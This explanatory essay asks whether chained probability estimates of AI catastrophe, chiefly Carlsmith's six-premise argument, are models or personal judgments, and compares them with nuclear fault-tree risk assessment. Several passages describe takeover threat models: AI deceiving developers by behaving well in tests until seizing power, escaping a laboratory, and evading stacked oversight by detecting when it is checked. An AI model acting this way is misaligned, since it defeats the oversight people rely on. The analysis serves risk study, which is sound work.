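# Are decomposed estimates of AI catastrophe models or judgments?

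## What is a decomposed estimate of AI catastrophe, and what could its numbers rest on?

A decomposed estimate of AI catastrophe, also called a chain estimate, is a probability reached in steps. The author splits the catastrophe into a sequence of events, gives each event a probability assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities together. Each step in the chain is called a premise. "Catastrophe" here usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In a typical chain, powerful AI arrives, it pursues something other than what its designers wanted, people decide to deploy it anyway and fail to correct it, and humanity loses control.

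Most of the numbers in public debate are given without the steps behind them. People in the field call such a number a "p(doom)", which began as an inside joke, according to *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay on what these figures mean. Its examples include 0 percent for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 95 percent or more for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Each of these is a credence, a person's degree of belief stated as a probability. An outsider who disagrees with one can do little except offer another. A chain of steps shows some of the reasoning, so a reader who accepts every step but one can change that one and redo the multiplication.

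This makes chains somewhat like the calculations engineers use to estimate how often a nuclear reactor will have a serious accident, which also multiply the probabilities of successive failures. But the resemblance may be superficial, because a chain could still be a personal judgment written out in six lines. To tell whether it is, one has to look at what the multiplication does and where its numbers come from.

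### The chain rule

The multiplication itself is textbook probability. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that B happens in the cases where A happens, and its definition is P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Rearranging gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Doing the same again with a further event C gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

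Suppose a traveller has to change trains once on the way to a wedding. Her first train runs late on 30 percent of days. When it is late, she thinks she has a 50 percent chance of missing her connection. If she misses it, there is a 40 percent chance that no later train will get her there before the ceremony. The chance that all three happen is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6 percent.

The second probability must be the chance that she misses the connection given that her first train is late. If she also misses it on 2 percent of the days when her first train is on time, because she goes to the wrong platform, then she misses it on 16.4 percent of all days. Multiplying the 30 percent by this overall rate would put the chance of "late and missed" at about 5 percent, when it is 15, because the overall rate includes the days when her first train is on time.

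The traveller could also miss the wedding by going to the wrong platform, even if the first train is on time. The 6 percent is therefore the probability of only one route to the outcome, and a lower bound on the probability of the outcome itself. Other routes add about half a percentage point for the traveller, but nobody knows how much they add for AI catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimates how likely AI systems are to permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He chose that date so that many readers, or their children, could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

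His argument concerns one type of system, which he calls APS, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system has three properties:

- It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
- It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
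- Its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and things.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, can plan but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith deliberately sets his threshold below "superintelligence" or "human-level AI". He wanted a condition necessary for danger, so he accepts that some systems above the threshold might pose little threat. He doubts that anyone has a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient.

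Carlsmith is concerned with misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend because of problems with its objectives. The condition about objectives excludes ordinary malfunction. A trading system that loses money because it misjudges a share price was still trying to do what its owners wanted, so Carlsmith does not count it as misaligned. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a bad presentation. He admits that he has no rigorous account of how to separate failures of objectives from other failures, and doubts that the line will always be easy to draw.

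The table below shows the chain. The last column, which Carlsmith does not print, gives the running product of the credences.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, if all the premises above are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
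| Some deployed APS systems do seek power in misaligned ways, with more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate comes to about 5 percent. He says he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that break one of the premises, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled".

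Carlsmith introduces each of his credences with the words "I'm going to say". He bases the 65 percent on feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on investigations by colleagues at Open Philanthropy and on expert and personal opinion. He puts 80 percent on incentives because he expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many tasks people want done, and withholds the other 20 percent because collections of narrow, specialized systems might do those tasks instead. He is torn on how difficult alignment will be. Developers select systems for measured performance without directly controlling their objectives, which makes trouble likely, but training hard against visible power-seeking might go a long way. He gives 40 percent to the step from a trillion dollars of damage (roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, by his reckoning) to total disempowerment. The gap is enormous,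 but a world that has already come so far down the chain seems to be in bad shape. He says he has not thought very much about the last premise.

These considerations are sensible, and each is open to argument, but none of them yields a number. A reader who agreed with everything Carlsmith wrote about alignment could put the probability at 25 percent or 60 percent without contradicting him.

Carlsmith describes his credences as "unstable, subjective", says that readers should hold them very lightly, and thinks his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. His central estimate moves between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations are salient to him, and combining his low-end or his high-end inputs widens the range to between 1 and 40 percent. He also worries that his scenario is a very specific way for things to go, since such visions of the future tend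 to be wrong, and that the people he talks to about AI risk are mostly people who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both concerns "hazily" in his credences, so each printed number already includes a correction that readers cannot reconstruct. He gives numbers anyway because he thinks a phrase like "significant risk" communicates worse and makes productive disagreement harder.

In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He did not revise the six credences, which still multiply to about 5 percent.

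Carlsmith made a later, vaguer statement when he left for the AI company Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. The sentence has no date or premises, and its wording is broader than power-seeking by 2070. It is consistent with the 2022 revision, but it would be a mistake to read the three figures as one estimate rising over time.

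### Three grounds for a probability

What would justify assigning 65 percent to a step, rather than 30 or 90? In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask a version of this question about the final number. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do with AI owes those people a justification, so any forecaster whose number supports the restriction should be able to explain that number to a skeptic. They know of only three ways to do that.

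Forecasters most commonly estimate a probability by induction, reasoning from past observations. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that no reference class is uniquely correct, and say that an estimate's reliability depends on how closely the past cases resemble the one at hand. The resemblance is almost perfect for a coin toss. For car accidents, different datasets might shift the estimate by about 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. A country leaving the euro is harder to classify, since it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction caused by AI is far harder still. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but they object that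 none of these bears on whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a trusted model of how something behaves. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who says his chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching, one by one, for a jewel hidden in one of six plaster busts. For AI, the unknowns are how technology will develop and how governments will behave, and no established theory covers either. Among existential risks, Narayanan and Kapoor think only asteroid impact can be estimated deductively, because it is purely physical. People have still tried to build models for AI, for instance by assuming that a human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. They find these assumptions tenuous, and note that such a model doesn't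 address loss of control anyway.

The remaining basis is subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgment. Their main evidence against it is how widely these judgments vary. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records at predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The 75th-percentile expert's estimate was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile superforecaster's. The written rationales contained no quantitative models, least of all about what would happen once powerful AI existed.

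A good track record can stand in for an explanation in geopolitics, where forecasters make hundreds of predictions that soon come true or fail. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to events with no precedent, and they add a mathematical argument about rare events. It compares a forecaster who knows and reports the true probability of everything with one who does the same but never goes below a floor ε, such as 1 percent. The two differ only on events whose true probability is below the floor, and then only slightly. The average gap between their scores is of order ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier score, two standard ways to grade probability forecasts. The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap despite the noise grows as one over the square of the gap, so as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶. For a floor of 1 percent, that means around a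 hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier score. The argument is strongest against small probabilities, but it still has some force against numbers like Carlsmith's. By the same rough scaling, detecting a 5 percent floor would take something like 160,000 forecasts under the logarithmic rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a subjective estimate still needs an inductive or deductive basis, which is their essay's most important claim for decomposed estimates. Calling an estimate subjective only relieves the forecaster of having to explain it. This can be reasonable because people are bad at explaining their intuitions even when the intuitions are sound. On this view, a hunch carries little information unless it draws on data or theory, and nobody can inspect how it does so.

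Many Bayesians would disagree, because under the subjective interpretation of probability, as the Cosmos Institute essay describes it, a person's credences only have to be consistent with one another. That seems to me a fair defense of having a credence but a poor reason for anyone else to adopt it, since consistency permits 5 percent and 95 percent equally. The subjective interpretation also doesn't remove the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued, and the essay follows him, that under every interpretation of probability, one must decide what kind of event a one-off event is before giving it a number, and different answers suggest different numbers.

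Narayanan and Kapoor are more open to criticism for their claim that policies restricting AI development are likely to increase existential risk. That is a probability judgment about the same unprecedented future, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. Their standard is demanding, and it applies to reassuring claims as much as to alarming ones.

They also never discuss chains of premises or mention Carlsmith. This matters because their case against induction is that extinction has no suitable reference class, and a chain can do without one if each step has its own ground. Some steps are much less unusual than human extinction. Their own two central uncertainties, developing superintelligent AI and losing control of it, already form a chain. Elsewhere in the essay they approve of forecasting clearly defined AI milestones, because these are not unique or rare events and forecasters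 can build up a record on them. That would cover a well-defined version of Carlsmith's premise about feasibility, but it is hard to see how it would cover the one about disempowerment.

### Structure and inputs

An estimate is model-based if its number follows from a stated structure and stated inputs that other people can check against data or established theory. It is judgment-based if the number comes from what a person or panel believes, and no procedure would lead someone else to the same number. Inductive and deductive probabilities are model-based, and subjective ones are judgment-based.

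The line between model-based and judgment-based estimates is a little blurry. An insurer uses judgment to choose the reference class, but accident records then determine the rate, and next year's records can show that it was wrong. An average of a hundred experts' answers is still a judgment-based estimate, however careful the survey, because the answers are beliefs. Anyone can repeat the averaging, but another hundred experts would give a different number.

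The wedding traveller's chain uses all three grounds. Her 30 percent for a late train comes from the railway's punctuality records. Her 40 percent for arriving too late is a deduction. If trains leave the junction every 50 minutes, she can wait at most 30, and she turns up at a random point in the cycle, then she will have to wait too long 20 times in 50. Her 50 percent for missing the connection is a guess about how fast she can drag a suitcase through a station she has never seen. The multiplication treats all three numbers the same way, so a reader can't tell from the resulting 6 percent that one of them was a guess.

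A chain like Carlsmith's resembles a model in that it has a stated structure, stated inputs and arithmetic that anyone can repeat. But correct multiplication cannot show that the steps describe how a catastrophe would come about, because the chain rule holds for any events. One could multiply the chance of rain in Lisbon tomorrow, the chance that a certain horse wins given the rain, and the chance that a certain senator resigns given both. The product would be the correct probability of all three events, but the calculation would not be a model of anything.

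Whether the structure of a decomposed estimate is a model and where its inputs come from are separate questions. The structure is a model if its steps are real stages of a process, in the right order, with no important route left out. The traveller has a sound structure with one guessed input. If she had flawless punctuality records for both trains but had forgotten that she also needs a bus from the station to the church, she would have good inputs in a bad structure, and better records would not correct the omission.

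Published disagreements with Carlsmith divide along the same line, between inputs and structure. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, kept the six premises and filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3 percent, and later thought 4 more accurate. His estimate was lower than Carlsmith's mainly because he was more optimistic about remedies, but he called the difference tiny next to the uncertainty. The closeness of the two estimates is also weak evidence that either is right, since both come from the same small field. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects that the chain is framed around how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. He suspects that this framing lowers estimates.

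Carlsmith's own estimate is harder to classify. In an appendix, he rebuilds the argument with three premises instead of six, assigns them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again gets about 5 percent. The two results are not independent, because he says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. So the total at least partly constrained the inputs. In 2022 he doubled the total, but the published premises and their probabilities stayed the same. A model's output changes only when someone changes the model or its inputs, so the new total reflects a change in Carlsmith's judgment that the published argument does not explain.

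## Does a chain of premises describe causes?

The multiplication in a chain of premises works whether or not each premise causes the next. The chain still reads like a causal story, in which developers build misaligned systems, so someone deploys them, so they do harm. Let M be the event that someone deploys misaligned AI systems, and H the event that large-scale harm occurs. Suppose P(M) = 0.4, P(H | M) = 0.5, and P(H | not M) = 0.1, since wars and pandemics can do large-scale harm without AI. The chain rule gives P(M and H) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Adding the probability of harm without M, which is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, gives P(H) = 0.26.

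The same rule works backward. Of every 26 cases with harm, 20 also have misaligned systems, so P(M | H) is 20/26, and 0.26 × 20/26 is again 0.2. This doesn't imply that the harm caused anyone to deploy the systems. Carlsmith's six premises can be put in 720 orders, and all of them give the same 5 percent if each credence is conditional on the premises that now come before it. He chose an order that is easy to think about, and it may well be the order in which things would happen, but the arithmetic is not evidence that it is.

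### What a causal model adds

A causal model has variables, arrows that run from causes to effects, and a rule for how each variable depends on the variables with arrows into it. Much of the theory comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of an expert workshop, credits him with the Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and arrows with conditional probabilities attached, and the do-calculus, a set of rules for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions.

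Jackson and colleagues value Bayesian networks partly because they make causal structure explicit. A modeler can show, for example, that the later stages of a cyberattack depend on the success of the earlier ones. But the arrows are causal only if the modeler claims they are, since a network with an arrow from M to H and one with an arrow from H to M can both reproduce the numbers above exactly. The causal claim is about what would happen if someone intervened. In Pearl's notation, P(H | not M) is the probability of harm in cases where M does not occur, while P(H | do(not M)) is the probability of harm if someone prevents M.

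Suppose that misaligned systems do the extra harm themselves. Preventing M then lowers the probability of harm from 0.26 to 0.1.

Now suppose that weak institutions cause both M and H, and that M has no effect on H. Institutions are weak with probability 0.5. When they are weak, developers deploy misaligned systems with probability 0.8, and large-scale harm occurs with probability 0.5 whether or not they do. When institutions are strong, nobody deploys misaligned systems, and the probability of harm is 0.02. Then P(M) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and P(H) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.26. These and the conditional probabilities are the same as before, but preventing M would not change the probability of harm.

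| | M causes H | Weak institutions cause both |
|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(H given M) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(H given not M) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(H) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| P(H) if someone prevents M | 0.1 | 0.26 |

Data on how often M and H occur could not distinguish these two worlds, and the chain contains even less information because it uses only the 0.4 and the 0.5. Its product can also be a misleading measure of progress. A law that stopped a random half of the misaligned deployments would cut the product from 0.2 to 0.1 in both worlds, but in the world with weak institutions, harm would be as likely as before.

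Whether the chain describes causes doesn't matter to someone who only wants a forecast, because 0.26 is correct either way. It does matter for choosing what to do, and for changing one premise and redoing the multiplication, the exercise that makes chains attractive. If a reader lowers P(M) because she thinks institutions are stronger than the author supposed, other probabilities may also have to change, and the chain doesn't show which.

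### The causes in Carlsmith's chain

The wording of Carlsmith's premises includes causal claims that multiplying their probabilities can't express. His fourth premise requires that systems seek power *because of* problems with their objectives, and his fifth that *this* power-seeking grows into the disempowerment of humanity. If misaligned systems sat idle while weak institutions caused a catastrophe, the fifth premise would be false. Because these causal claims are part of how he defines the events, his credences already include his confidence in them.

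The other premises are more mixed. The feasibility of APS systems is a precondition, since it permits a catastrophe without bringing one about. Strong incentives are a cause in the ordinary sense, because they influence developers' decisions. The third premise compares two engineering difficulties, so it describes a standing condition that would make later events more likely. The sixth classifies an outcome rather than describing a step in a process, since disempowerment would itself be an existential catastrophe if the future that followed had little value. Carlsmith treats that as a question about whether AI systems would end up with good objectives.

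Carlsmith describes most of the mechanisms in the prose between the premises. Competition may lead a developer that would otherwise spend time on safety to accept more risk to keep its place in a race, and each such choice pushes its rivals to accept more risk too. Carlsmith does not think this is inevitable, and points out that drug companies also gain from being first, without a race to the bottom on safety. A system might also deceive its developers by behaving well in tests so that it is deployed, and might go on behaving well long after release, until other failures have weakened society enough to make seizing power worthwhile. Small early failures, or "warning shots", could reduce the risk by leading to recalls, regulations and treaties, much as nuclear accidents contributed to countries like the United States building less nuclear power.

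Each of these mechanisms affects several premises. Deception would make misaligned systems more attractive to deploy (the third premise), more likely to do damage once deployed (the fourth) and harder to correct (the fifth). Competition encourages reckless deployment and, because caution reduces capability, also leaves careful developers with weaker systems for containing the reckless ones. In a causal diagram, competition and deception would each have arrows to several premises, like the weak institutions in the example. Carlsmith instead allows for them by judgment, separately in each credence. A chain also goes through each premise once, in one direction, so it can't represent a race or a repeated cycle of failure and correction.

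The closest thing to a causal model in Carlsmith's report is its one diagram with arrows, which shows a decision about whether to deploy a system. In it, testing effort, past experience with alignment problems and possible deception by the system shape what the decision-makers believe about its alignment. Those beliefs determine how they weigh profit, prestige and power against liability, reputation and danger to themselves. Carlsmith calls the diagram a toy and gives no probabilities for it.

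### Omitted routes

A catastrophe from power-seeking AI could happen before 2070 without all six premises being true, so Carlsmith calls estimates based on them lower bounds. For example, a dangerous system might break out of its training environment without anyone deciding to deploy it, or a system that falls short of his APS definition might seek power. He adds a percentage point or two to his estimate for cases like these. He leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI giving power to the wrong people, or misalignment that does damage without power-seeking.

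The trillion-dollar damage threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise may exclude a further route to catastrophe. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) turns his chain of premises into a software model, and one of the developers reports a workshop discussion of it in a comment under the article. The participants imagined people delegating more and more power to a system that seems aligned and acquires its resources legally. They also imagined a silent coup by manipulation and economic pressure. In some of these scenarios, a trillion dollars of damage seemed to them an unnatural intermediate stage. Carlsmith remarks that a misaligned system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. Taken literally, his fourth premise would then be false, although humanity would have lost control in the way that worries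 him. The workshop also raised "structural" routes, in which rapid technological or social change spirals into catastrophe without any one system or person seeking power.

The product is a lower bound on Carlsmith's total credence, assuming his six inputs are what he really believes, but it isn't a lower bound on the actual risk. If he has overestimated the difficulty of alignment, 5 percent could be too high even after including every omitted route.

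The routes to catastrophe that the chain omits also limit what it can show about prevention. On Carlsmith's figures, a measure that made one premise certainly false would remove his 5 percent and leave the one or two percentage points for everything else. But that assumes the measure doesn't change the risk from the other routes. A ban on deploying APS systems, for instance, might lead developers to keep more of them running in laboratories, and one could escape.

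### Models that draw the links

Five years before Carlsmith's report, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a much fuller diagram in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Their model is a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers use for nuclear plants. It starts with the catastrophe at the top and works down through the events that could combine to produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all occur to produce the event above them, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

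The upper part of the tree looks much like Carlsmith's chain, since it also requires six conditions to hold together. It must be possible for an AI to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. Someone must build the initial "seed" AI, and containment must fail. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals must fail, the AI must not arrive at safe goals on its own, and it must not be deterred from acting on unsafe ones.

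The alternative routes begin lower down. The seed AI could be a new design or a complete emulation of a human brain. Emulation has its own AND gate, because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Safety work could fail because nobody attempts it, or through a mistake in theory, a coding error or an adversary's interference. Some of the OR gates, such as those for types of seed AI and for ways that safety work can fail, also include an "other" branch. These branches show readers where something may be missing, but anyone who assigned a probability to "other seed AI" would be guessing about designs that nobody has thought of.

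Barrett and Baum sometimes do not know which gate is right. Developers could build safety measures into an AI before launch or apply them while it improves itself. If either type would be enough, the goals are unsafe only when both fail, which makes an AND gate. If both types are needed, one failure is enough, which makes an OR gate. If each type has an independent 30 percent chance of failing, the AND gate gives a 9 percent chance of unsafe goals and the OR gate gives 51 percent. Barrett and Baum label such gates "AND/OR?" and suggest assigning a probability to each possibility. The choice is easy to get wrong. They write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if measures to confine the resulting superintelligence fail, but their next sentence says both must fail. The second version fits their definition of containment better, because either measure would keep the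 AI from gaining control.

Unlike a plain fault tree, the tree also has nodes for interventions, including review boards for risky research, funding for safety work and confinement of the AI. Separate arrows run from the review-board node to each way of building a seed AI, because boards might be good at supervising large dedicated projects but bad at noticing a dangerous AI that emerges from existing networks. These arrows are causal claims of the kind that a chain lacks. The evidence for them is thin, because Barrett and Baum took the tree's structure from published writing on superintelligence, most of it theoretical. They give no probabilities, because the values are too uncertain for them to estimate rigorously without much more research.

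The tree covers only superintelligence that comes from self-improvement and gains a decisive advantage over humanity, so it excludes the slow loss of control to many lesser systems that Carlsmith wanted to include. Barrett and Baum also assume, for the purposes of the paper, that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not inherently a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith gives a 95 percent probability that permanent disempowerment would be one.

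*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarizes the largest of these mapping efforts. The project team started with a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk. They expanded it with a literature review and advice from experts, and built software that can take probability estimates. The posts that introduced the project, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, present it as an aid to exploration, planning and decisions. They cover several paths to advanced AI and the possible effects of different safety research programs, so the map includes interventions as well as alternative routes.

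The map's nodes, however, are hypotheses that people argue about, and a link between two hypotheses need not be causal. For instance, the speed at which human intelligence evolved may be a reason to expect fast or slow progress in AI, but it won't affect the pace of that progress. Such links help a reader find out why two experts disagree. To use the map for choosing interventions, the reader would have to separate the causal links from the others.

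The software model by Martin and colleagues came out of the same project. It has about 150 objects, but its account of catastrophe is still Carlsmith's six premises multiplied together. Most of the rest handles opinions. Users can enter their own credences or choose those of reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report. The median reviewer's answers imply a 9.15 percent chance of catastrophe, and a few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept the six-step breakdown. Another part of the diagram deals with "outside views", such as the poor record of past predictions of extinction, which users rate and weigh against the chain. Dashed arrows mark considerations that should influence the user's thinking but that the software does not use in its calculations.

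Martin and colleagues leave out shared causes and treat uncertainty about each premise as independent of uncertainty about the others, though they acknowledge that it probably isn't. The average product of two probabilities is E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y), where E is an average and the covariance measures how far x and y rise and fall together. Suppose someone thinks two premises each have a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, with both values equally likely. If the premises are unrelated, the average product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one hidden factor, such as the quality of institutions, makes both high or both low, the average is (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34. A diagram that showed the hidden factor would account for the difference.

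They also discuss a disagreement about structure that no choice of inputs would settle. Carlsmith lists things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Nate Soares, who expects alignment to be extremely hard, lists things that must all go right to avoid one, partly because any of the many groups building advanced AI might cause it. If each probability is a single number, either framing can express the same risk. The dispute is about where the world is heading without special effort, and whether people would muddle through this threat as they have earlier ones. Martin and colleagues think that modelers should be uncertain about the framing and compare models of both types, but their software contains only Carlsmith's.

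The economist Tyler Cowen complains that after 20 years of discussion there isn't a single model of how AI is supposed to end the world. A commenter on the article replies that this one plausibly qualifies, because it "runs through causal steps where each individual thing is conditioned on the previous thing". The example of M and H shows why conditioning isn't enough. The commenter argues more convincingly that nobody expects one set of equations to cover politics as well as technology. Forecasts for COVID combined an epidemic model with assumptions about how the public would behave, and people who assess the risk of a war over Taiwan rely on war games and expert opinion.

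That seems fair, but the epidemic model in the comparison passes the causal test. Its equations link contacts between people to new infections, so an epidemiologist can halve the contacts and calculate how many infections that would prevent. If a user of Martin and colleagues' software halves the credence on misaligned deployment, the final probability also halves. That shows how the answer depends on the user's opinion, but not whether a policy that reduced such deployments would reduce the risk by as much.

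## How does a nuclear fault tree differ from a chain of premises about AI?

Nuclear engineers can calculate how much adding a pump to a plant would reduce the chance of an accident, much as epidemiologists can calculate how an intervention would affect an epidemic. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), combines diagrams of how accidents happen with records of how often equipment fails. Before PRA, their estimates were more like a p(doom). In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission needed a probability for a reactor accident that might kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission relied on a poll of experts, estimated the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

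### From a broken pipe to a core-damage frequency

A reactor needs cooling even after shutdown, because radioactive material in the core's fuel keeps giving off heat. If nothing removes that heat, the core melts. An analyst therefore starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power, and works out which cooling systems would have to respond.

The next step is to draw an event tree, which runs forward in time from the initiating event and splits at each safety system into a success branch and a failure branch. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event times the probability of each later branch, given everything earlier on the path.

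The first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. For one of the two reactors studied, the analysts expected the grid to fail 0.2 times a year. The backup feedwater system, which should then remove the reactor's heat, would fail in 1.5 of every 10,000 outages. One outage in five would last more than about an hour. Since 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, this sequence would melt a core about six times in a million years of reactor operation.

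The two figures for the grid came from experience. Nobody had statistics on failures of the whole backup system, so the analysts calculated its probability of failure with a fault tree, the type of diagram that Barrett and Baum later drew for superintelligence. In the nuclear tree, the gates connect the system's failure to events that people do have records of, such as a pump failing to start or a technician leaving a valve shut.

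To get a probability out of the tree, the analyst finds its minimal cut sets, which are groups of failures that are each just enough to cause the failure at the top. Suppose a system has three components, A, B and C, and works as long as any two of them work. Its minimal cut sets are the pairs A and B, A and C, and B and C. If each component fails independently once in 1,000 demands, each pair has a one in a million chance of failing together, and the system fails about three times in a million. In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024), Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca asked a chatbot to write this tree, and it left out the third pair. That would have lowered the estimated probability of system failure by about a third. They could see the mistake because three components make only three pairs.

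The analyst puts the results of the fault trees into the event trees and adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged core. The total is the core-damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety case for a newer British reactor design, presents its results in the same form.

Carlsmith's chain has the form of a single path through an event tree, whereas WASH-1400 examined thousands of paths. In a fault tree, the chain would be one minimal cut set with six members.

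### Two pumps, one cause

Suppose a cooling system needs only one of its two pumps, and each pump fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands.

But both pumps may have come from the same factory, and the same technician may have serviced them on the same afternoon. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures are common-cause failures, meaning that a single cause disables both pumps. The fault tree now has an OR gate at the top, because the system fails if the shared cause occurs (0.0001) or if the pumps fail separately (0.0009 × 0.0009, or about 0.0000008). The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than before. A third identical pump would hardly help, since the shared cause would probably disable it too, but a pump of a different design might help.

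WASH-1400 found that the backup feedwater system was nearly four times as likely to fail when the grid was down, largely because its electric pumps then depended on emergency diesel generators, and two reactors at the site shared one of these. Elsewhere in the plant, two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of a low-pressure cooling system. If the first stuck open, nobody could tell, so the plant might run for months with only the second holding. WASH-1400 calculated that testing each valve monthly would make their combined failure about 20 times less likely.

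A chain of premises can account for shared causes correctly without mentioning them. If the first pump fails, the second has about a 0.1 chance of failing too, so the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. But someone who hasn't thought about the technician will write 0.001 for the second pump as well, and the multiplication won't reveal the mistake.

The same thing can happen with premises about AI. If a developer's tests, an outside evaluator and monitoring after release each miss a dangerous system 10 percent of the time, and the misses are independent, the system gets past all three once in 1,000 times. If a fifth of the misses at each stage instead come from a system that behaves well whenever it can tell that someone is checking, it gets past all three about once in 50. Commercial pressure could have a similar effect by shortening the tests and discouraging anyone from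 acting on the monitoring.

Carlsmith allows for dependence between premises by judgment, for instance in his 40 percent for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to total disempowerment. Engineers can estimate such an allowance for pumps by counting how often two fail together, but Carlsmith had no comparable events to count.

### What the Lewis committee accepted and rejected

WASH-1400, an NRC study led by the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, took three years, 70 person-years of work and about four million dollars. It put the probability of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. For the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. Commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, so the team could not have obtained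 the figure by counting past accidents.

Critics attacked the calculations in WASH-1400, and in 1977 the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the method sound. They described fault trees and event trees as just an application of logic, and said WASH-1400 had been good at ranking accidents by importance. They also accepted that the analysts had to use subjective probabilities for some steps, noting that racetrack odds are subjective and still match the results remarkably well over the long run. But they thought this accuracy depended on long experience with the type of event, and wanted extra caution where nobody had any, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

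The committee could not tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low, but it was sure that the error band was much too narrow. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the interviewer asked Lewis whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure whether they were, and Lewis said that was "exactly right."

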